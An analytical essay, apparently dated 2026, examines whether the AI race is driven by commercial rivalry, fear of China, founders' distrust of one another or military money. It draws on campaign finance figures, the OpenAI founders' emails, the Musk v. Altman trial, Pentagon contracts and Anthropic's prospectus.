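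The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, nearly all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. NOTUS (2026) reported that the wider network, including nonprofit groups, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Meta set up two super PACs of its own to influence state politics.

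People at Anthropic backed Public First, a network that supports tighter rules and was founded to counter Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the spending on the race slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on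 AI safety, so the industry defeated an opponent but did not gain an ally.

By the end of the midterm cycle, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats and gained little. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

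Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres did more to shape the result. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told staff around the same time that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

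The spending is better evidence of motives than of influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn officials about China, yet Brockman and Amodei funded opposite sides of a fight over AI regulation. If fear of China determined what they wanted from Congress, they should have wanted roughly the same thing. They might share that fear but disagree about whether safety rules slow companies down much, so the split weakens the strategic explanation without refuting it. The split also counts against a simple version of the commercial explanation, in which every AI company cites China to escape regulation.

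### Where the inference fails

Critics can easily show that citing competition with China serves the speaker's interests. They often conclude that this competition is not the speaker's motive, but that doesn't follow, because a sincere person and an opportunist would both make a claim that is useful to them.

Suppose an executive who truly fears China has a 90% chance of raising it before a Senate committee, and one who doesn't care has an 80% chance of doing so because it works. Someone who thought an executive was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to about 53% after hearing the testimony, so the testimony is very weak evidence of sincerity. Behaviour is evidence of insincerity only if an opportunist is more likely to show it than a sincere executive. Altman's 2017 pitch meets that test if he had no good grounds for the claim, and so does Zuckerberg's sudden change of tone. OpenAI's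 30 mentions of China do not, because anyone writing to that White House had strong reason to mention China.

Profiting from a belief can be a sign that someone holds it. Transformer notes that Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and that the fund, which mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies, reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The profit gives him a reason to promote the race, but investing this way would be unwise if he didn't expect an enormous build-out of AI. His investments suggest he is sincere about how fast AI will grow, but they aren't evidence that he fears China, because the same shares would rise in a purely commercial boom.

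People in the same company also want different things. A chief executive may worry about Chinese superintelligence, while the policy team may choose whichever argument will persuade a particular senator, and investors may care only about the return. Transformer's reporter accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The lobbying record mainly shows what policy staff and donors thought would persuade officials, and is weaker evidence of why the company is training its next model.

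Officials also have their own reasons, independent of companies, to accept this argument. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that the framing comes largely from state actors and policy pundits who see AI as vital to national security. Critics in the same literature reply that it promotes the interests of technology companies and defence contractors. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, rejects much of the race narrative but accepts that Washington's strategic concerns are genuine. Biden's senior officials were blunter in private than in public, telling Axios reporters that they calculated every move to stay ahead of China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the result to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Lobbyists who had noticed this would talk about China whether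 or not their employers believed the argument.

Her remark also poses a difficulty for the commercial view. If the word China really does get things done, strategic competition drives the race in practice, because without it the companies would get fewer permits, contracts and exemptions, and would build more slowly. Two sources describe the arms race as an enabler as much as a pretext. The AI Now Institute argues that it brings American AI companies government patronage, shields them from regulation and makes them seem too strategically important to fail. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the story of an AGI arms race justifies aggressive investment and lets private companies shape policy to entrench their control.

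The lobbying cases alone give this view only modest support. OpenAI's 2017 request failed, California's governor gave other reasons for his veto, and the super PACs mostly lost. The measures the companies obtained in 2025 came from an administration already inclined to grant them.

The pretext could also become a cause if China reacts to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race takes hold. American companies would then face the state rivalry they had exaggerated, and it would be reasonable to fear it.

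### What the view predicts

If the companies mainly race each other, a release from an American rival should disrupt a lab's plans at least as much as an equally good Chinese one. The companies' investment should follow expected customer demand, and military revenue should be too small to explain it. They should treat the Pentagon like any other large customer, accepting its terms when the contract is worth the trouble and refusing when they would lose too many employees or other customers.

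The two explanations differ most sharply in what they predict about slowing down. A lab that mainly fears its American competitors should be willing to slow down if a law binds all of them at once, even if China agrees to nothing. A lab that mainly fears China should reject such a law unless it thinks the American lead is comfortable, and should put most of its effort into getting Beijing to agree. The conditions a company attached to a request for a pause would therefore show which motive it had.

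Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, which counts somewhat against the commercial view. If defenders of that view explain every such sacrifice as a clever investment, no evidence could count against it.

Commercial rivalry also explains the pace since ChatGPT better than it explains how the race began. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with nothing to sell and had no customers when Altman made his pitch in 2017, so its founders must have wanted AGI for some other reason.

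## The view that founders' fears and ambitions drive them

The best evidence for the third view, that the race began because a few people did not trust one another with AGI, comes from the private correspondence of OpenAI's founders. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and many of their emails became public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI published in its defence.

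### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it when the right course wasn't obvious.

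Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI lab, in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By then OpenAI was already racing Google. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

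China comes up in one exchange, on July 21, 2017, when Musk sent Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, an article about Beijing's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Musk warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and called this perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company and then, at some unknown date, to government project. But Musk and Brockman had discussed giving up the nonprofit structure eight days earlier, so the article can't have been the original reason for the change. Musk's warning was also about theft, which is a different fear from China building AGI by itself.

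The emails are a partial record. The parties released them in a dispute over promises about a charity, and may have discussed China elsewhere. Altman may also have named Google as the rival because Musk already feared it, just as he may have chosen China to suit the intelligence officials he pitched in 2017. But Musk was the donor and had no pitch to make when he told Brockman how much DeepMind frightened him.

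The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk had wanted a "counterpoint" to a company with all the money, computers and talent, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that what Musk really cared about was winning the AI race with Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both accounts name Google as the rival. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) points out that it never reached the allegations, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the founding is true.

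### Disease, science and control

Fear of Google explains why OpenAI's founders wanted to be first, but not why anyone wanted AGI at all. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Its leader, Demis Hassabis, was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries than in the rivalry, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). His work on predicting protein structures, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, supports this.

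Amodei gives a similar reason. He trained as a biologist, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medicine. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with this motive has a reason to hurry even without a rival, because people die each year that cures are delayed.

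The desire for control is clearest in the 2017 quarrel. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit OpenAI and to own more than half of it, though he promised his control would soon be diluted. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman emailed him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motive. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

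At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). As a defendant, Altman had a strong reason to make Musk look power-hungry. The 2017 email is better evidence, because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it while they still hoped to keep working with Musk.

OpenAI was founded to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, but in under ten years distrust had led people who left it to start three competing labs. Amodei and six colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has since said that the group shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more compute and that more compute would not by itself make them safe. He has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft drove them out, and said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you can leave with people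 you trust and pursue your own. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

Meta fits this account badly. In 2016 Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical", according to a message from The New York Times in the email archive, but Meta still joined the race.

### The same argument with a different rival

Altman's first email to Musk contains an argument that founders have used ever since:

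1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how it turns out.
3. The likeliest winner is careless or wants too much power.
4. We should therefore build it first.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei make the same case for an American lead, with China in place of Google. Both arguments also include the idea that a lead compounds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, testifying for Musk, told the court that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big advantage and would pull further and further ahead.

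OpenAI at first limited the argument. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. OpenAI's charter, published that April, says the company must be at the cutting edge to have any influence on safety. It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and its founders were unlikely to find one because they distrusted every other lab.

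Anthropic has the most developed version. Amodei wants the company to lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices so as not to lose staff and customers. He says he never meant to rush to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Some outside evidence supports this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. It is harder to show that the frameworks made anyone's models safer.

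Amodei concedes that leading gives a lab more influence but also accelerates the field. Whether a careful newcomer helps depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if an existing lab wins and 10% if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of winning, its entry lowers the overall risk to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and raises each one's risk by a quarter, the overall risk is about 21%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. Amodei would reply that imitation lowers the other labs' risk too. Nobody has measured either effect, and a founder is poorly placed to judge them impartially, because he might have to conclude that he should not have founded the company.

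The first step, that someone will build AGI anyway, is weaker for companies than for countries. The same legislature and courts could hold back all the American labs at once, but nobody can do that to the United States and China. A founder who wants to keep the argument therefore needs a rival outside the reach of American law. Amodei points to one when he writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. China may therefore matter to the founders, even though fear of it did not start their companies, because they can cite it in reply to the objection that the government could stop all of them.

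### The stated goals of AGI projects

Before ChatGPT's release, two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, recorded the stated goals of AGI developers. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched research papers, conference proceedings and the web for every active project and found 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects and established that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. They left out work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, unless its developers explicitly aimed at AGI.

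Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only goals that a project's own team had stated, and many teams stated more than one. They counted any military connection, even a grant for basic research.

| | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 70 | 72 |
| Stated goal: benefit humanity | 33 | 38 |
| Stated goal: advance knowledge | 28 | 26 |
| Stated goal: profit | 4 | 3 |
| Stated goal: military advantage | 0 | 0 |
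| Known military connections | 10 | 9 |

Most of the nine projects with military connections in 2020 were American university groups with research grants, and two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was openly pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they could not rule out secret programmes. They found that two other projects had no military connections, and could not determine whether the remaining 61, including OpenAI and DeepMind, had any.

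Stated goals are weak evidence of motives, as the figures for profit show. Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, yet only three listed profit as a goal. Some of the 38 that said they aimed to benefit humanity presumably had other goals too, and a project seeking military advantage might have kept quiet about it to avoid putting off researchers. The surveys also give a hobbyist's side project the same weight as DeepMind. They are stronger evidence about governments, because a large state programme would have been harder to miss than a private ambition. In 2020 there was no visible sign of the race that Washington now describes, but OpenAI and DeepMind were already among the four largest projects in the world.

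Anthropic and xAI did not exist in 2020, and deep learning, which the surveys mostly set aside, has since become the way to build frontier models. Military connections are also no longer rare. Axios reports that in the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose".

### Whether the founders still set the pace

The founders probably did affect when the race began. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but was slow to release it. It might have waited longer without OpenAI, which might not have been founded if Altman and Musk had trusted Google in 2015.

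But their fear of Google also made them dependent on investors. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's cluster from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware, which no charity could raise. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's company Tesla, told him that becoming a for-profit company would bring in investment, but warned that building a product would distract from research and that investors might push too hard in the wrong directions. By March, Altman was planning to let large companies invest for a return of up to 50 times their money. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers defended the eventual restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

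The founders also became rich. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI and that his stake is now worth about $7 billion. Brockman put his own stake at more than $20 billion. Sutskever's decision to turn down the salary is good evidence of his motives in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give him, but weak evidence of anyone's motives now. As early as 2017, he and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

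Two episodes suggest that one founder's scruples can no longer slow the field. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. A year later OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, though they may also have liked working for him.

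Google may soon provide another test. It has moved Hassabis from head of DeepMind to chairman, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*. If Gemini keeps improving as quickly without him in charge, Google's part in the race probably no longer depends on his ambitions.

Even after the company's listing, Anthropic's founders still have enough votes to choose a slower course, and Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But the founders can't train the next model without money from customers and investors.

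## How military money compares with commercial money

Very little of the labs' money comes from the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Military money can therefore pay for only a small part of the labs' work on AGI, although the government can influence a company without being one of its bigger customers.

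### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon gave few details of the contracts at the time. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies were to help develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for unspecified national security missions. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet sued to obtain. The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The Pentagon now uses tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks.

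The contracts also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the labs datasets for testing models on military tasks, and brief them on missions and threats to inform what they develop and release. The military could therefore influence the direction of the labs' work in ways the dollar figures don't capture. For example, a lab that learns its model misreads radar logs might add radar logs to the next training run. The Intercept reports no case of a lab changing its plans for this reason, though the redactions could hide one.

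In return, the labs agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, run simulated crises with its staff and forecast the risks of their own future models. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because the labs tend to stress risks that suit them in their forecasts, such as a supposed AI arms race. If she is right, the Pentagon is paying the companies for advice that encourages it to buy more from them.

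The work grew after 2025 as amendments added products, whose descriptions the government redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, covers classified networks and lets the company send engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the combatant commands that run American operations in each region. In two of the documents that The Intercept received, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

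In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. DW lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, and an official said some formal contracts were still to come, according to the Miami Herald.

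### Ceilings and payments

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, and actual payments can be far smaller. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million award, it committed just under $2 million.

The most thorough public count of federal AI contracts, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, shows the same gap on a larger scale. A separate summary of the results, *Federal AI Spending in 2026* by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, puts the potential value of all federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion in 2024. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of that value. But the government had obligated (legally committed itself to pay) only $7.2 billion, or about 8% of the potential value. If it obligated the same share of a $200 million contract, the lab would get about $16 million. Some of these contracts are new, so the 8% will probably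 rise.

The 2024 figure for obligations is less certain. Dawson and colleagues give $675 million, which fits the 966% increase they report. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), by the same three researchers, gives $355 million, which would make the increase about twice as large. Either way, military demand for AI is growing very quickly from a small base. Fortune (2024) found that in the two years after ChatGPT's release the Pentagon awarded roughly $670 million to nearly 323 companies for AI work, an average of about $2 million each.

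Most of the new money goes to organisations that don't train frontier models. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, and the contractors ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the vendors that dominate the total. These vendors mostly adapt AI to the government's needs, connect it to government data and keep it running. Some of the money may reach the labs when the vendors buy access to the labs' models, but Dawson and colleagues don't trace it.

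Budget figures are harder to use because they depend on what counts as AI. GovExec (2025) put the Pentagon's AI funding for fiscal 2025 at $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion, roughly the same as the year before. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and money spent on their motors and airframes does not finance AGI. Public counts may also omit contracts with intelligence agencies because they are secret. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, warns that there are few safeguards to ensure a proper accounting of what military AI costs.

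### What customers and investors pay

The best public record of a frontier lab's revenue is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile based on the amended version of November 2, puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. The company's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion.

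Sacra gives several breakdowns of this revenue, but none separates government customers from private ones. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers provided the rest. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they accounted for 74% of that year's revenue.

No single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months, and American accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer. The government's direct purchases, including classified ones, therefore came to at most about $3.3 billion of the $33.2 billion total. The true figure is probably far lower, because Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. The $3.3 billion limit excludes agencies' use of the models through contractors or cloud companies.

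The other labs' filings are less useful. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), so the revenue figures in the filing are not public. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites and sells communications to the armed forces. The government's share of SpaceX's total revenue would mostly reflect rockets and satellites, and would be little help in working out who pays for Grok.

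The Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI is small beside SpaceX's other business. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter, notes that SpaceX's filing discloses a deal under which Anthropic, a direct competitor, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At that rate, SpaceX receives $200 million about every five days. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so it may not last.

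Investors have supplied even more than customers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, according to Sacra, and its listing in November raised a further $81.3 billion. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI's funding round grew from $110 billion in February to $122 billion by March, Your AI Reference (2026) reports. The four Pentagon contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, less than 1% of what Anthropic alone raised privately in the first five months of the year.

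Some of the investors are states, though not the United States. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's February round, and Abu Dhabi's MGX was a co-lead. Their governments may have strategic reasons to want a stake in a leading lab, but giving the United States a military advantage over China is unlikely to be the main one.

The labs spend most of this money on compute. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion due within 12 months. The federal AI contracts in the Brookings count have a combined potential value of about a tenth of that commitment. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $107 million a day, so the full $200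 million from the Pentagon would have covered less than two days.

Google and Meta spend on a similar scale, partly from advertising income. At the start of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta expected $115 billion to $135 billion. Google has since announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta is spending on this scale even though it received none of the four Pentagon contracts and was not among the seven companies in the May agreements.

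Commercial income also gives the labs a reason to hurry that military contracts don't. Azhar (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If a new model arrived half a year late, the company would have to depend on products its customers were already abandoning. It is also under pressure on price, and price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

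Anthropic's warnings to investors are consistent with this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A prospectus is better evidence than a speech because a company can be sued if it is misleading. But lawyers write prospectuses to cover every way an investor might lose money, so this one would probably emphasize commercial rivals whatever the founders privately feared.

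### The contract as a share of revenue

Companies often quote an annualised revenue, or "run rate", which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within a single year, its share would have been:

$200 million ÷ $47,000 million = 0.0043, or about 0.4%

Spread evenly over three years, the contract would bring in $67 million a year, or 0.14%. Multiplying the third quarter's $17 billion by four gives an annual rate of $68 billion, which reduces the shares to 0.3% for the whole contract and 0.1% for one year of it.

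OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion, so the same contract comes to less than 0.5% of its revenue. Fortune cautions that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently, but even if OpenAI's true figure were half as large, the share would still be only about 1%.

| | Annualised revenue | $200 million paid in one year | $200 million spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 3.6% | 1.2% |
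| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | over $40 billion | under 0.5% | under 0.17% |

The contract was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate $200 million in a year would have been 3.6% of its revenue. That is about what a business might get from one large customer, which is worth some effort to win but not enough to determine what the company builds.

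Anthropic's experience in 2026 is close to a direct test of what happens when a lab loses military money. After Trump's order in February, its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the order, and the order did not remove strategic competition, but the lab did not need the government's business to keep racing.

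### Why a small share may understate the influence

Companies often accept small contracts in the hope of large ones. In late 2024, another Fortune (2024) article described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but the relationship with Silicon Valley as potentially huge. To supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, the Pentagon would have to spend $6.8 billion a year with the company, 34 times the ceiling of the 2025 contract. That is less than 1% of a military budget of nearly $1 trillion, so it is possible. But so far, Anthropic's commercial sales have grown so fast that the contract's share of its revenue has fallen by more than 90% in a year.

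The labs' low prices suggest that they want something other than immediate income from the government. OpenAI agreed to give federal agencies discounted access to ChatGPT, according to ExecutiveGov, and in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. A lab might do this to get officials used to its product before charging full price, or to earn goodwill with regulators. The low price doesn't show which motive a lab has, because an executive who wanted American agencies to stay ahead of China's would make the same offer.

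Security clearances can make a small contract more valuable. A company needs cleared staff and approved systems before it can work on classified networks, and a competitor that starts later may need a long time to catch up. But the Pentagon seems determined not to let any lab keep such a lead. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said relying on a single company would have been irresponsible, The Commercial Dispatch reports. The Pentagon signed with seven companies within about three months of its break with Anthropic.

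Military approval may also reassure other buyers, such as banks and hospitals, that a model is secure. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost that approval when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a company's products from the work of military contractors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government's actions could cause material revenue losses and damage its reputation with private customers. Executives said the designations could cost it billions of dollars in sales in 2026, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of its contract. Anthropic was suing the government and had reason to stress the harm, and its later growth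 suggests that many customers stayed. Still, a lab has much more to lose from the government's disapproval than from the end of its contract.

The government could matter most as a guarantor. If a lab borrowed $100 billion for data centres and a federal guarantee lowered its interest rate by one percentage point, it would save $1 billion a year, five times the whole $200 million contract. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within a day, and Altman said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. Officials rejected a federal bailout for AI at the time, but their answer might change if a leading lab could not meet its commitments while China seemed close behind. Faster permits and help with electricity are also worth money to the labs, though they never appear as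 revenue.

A different group of companies relies heavily on military money. Governments supplied about 55% of Palantir's revenue in 2024, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, sells mostly to armed forces. Scale AI combines military contracts with commercial work. Dependence on military money can leave companies exposed to budget cuts. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes a 1993 Pentagon dinner, which contractors later called "the Last Supper", where deputy secretary of defense William Perry warned defence executives that shrinking budgets would not support all their companies. A wave of mergers followed. Similar budget cuts today could transform Palantir or Anduril but would barely affect Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue.

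These companies can still pass military demand on to the labs. Anthropic agreed in 2024 to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software and Amazon's cloud. When an analyst uses Claude through them, the revenue may look like it came from an ordinary sale to a technology company. These indirect sales are probably small next to Anthropic's other business, but no published breakdown shows their size.

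## What policy made in the name of competition has changed

The government matters to the labs more for its control over who may buy chips, where data centres can go and which models companies may release than for what it buys from them. Officials have justified nearly every major AI measure since 2021 by citing national security or the rivalry with China. Far fewer of those measures changed how fast American labs could build, and some held American companies back.

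| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | Hold back Chinese rivals |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Lowers costs, and adds voluntary testing |
| AI Action Plan and permitting order, July 2025 | Lower costs and remove rules |
| Federal challenges to state AI laws, from December 2025 | Remove rules |
| Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, 2026 | Loosen the hold on Chinese rivals |
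| Ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Restrains an American company |
| Government review of new models, August 2026 | Restrains American companies, if they take part |

### The commission and the officials who followed it

Much of this policy goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's *Final Report* also lists Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as members, so people from companies that sell cloud computing helped write the advice to the government on AI.

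Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, told Congress that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. They wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's, and they wanted allies to join the United States in controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. But their commission thought the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce", Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

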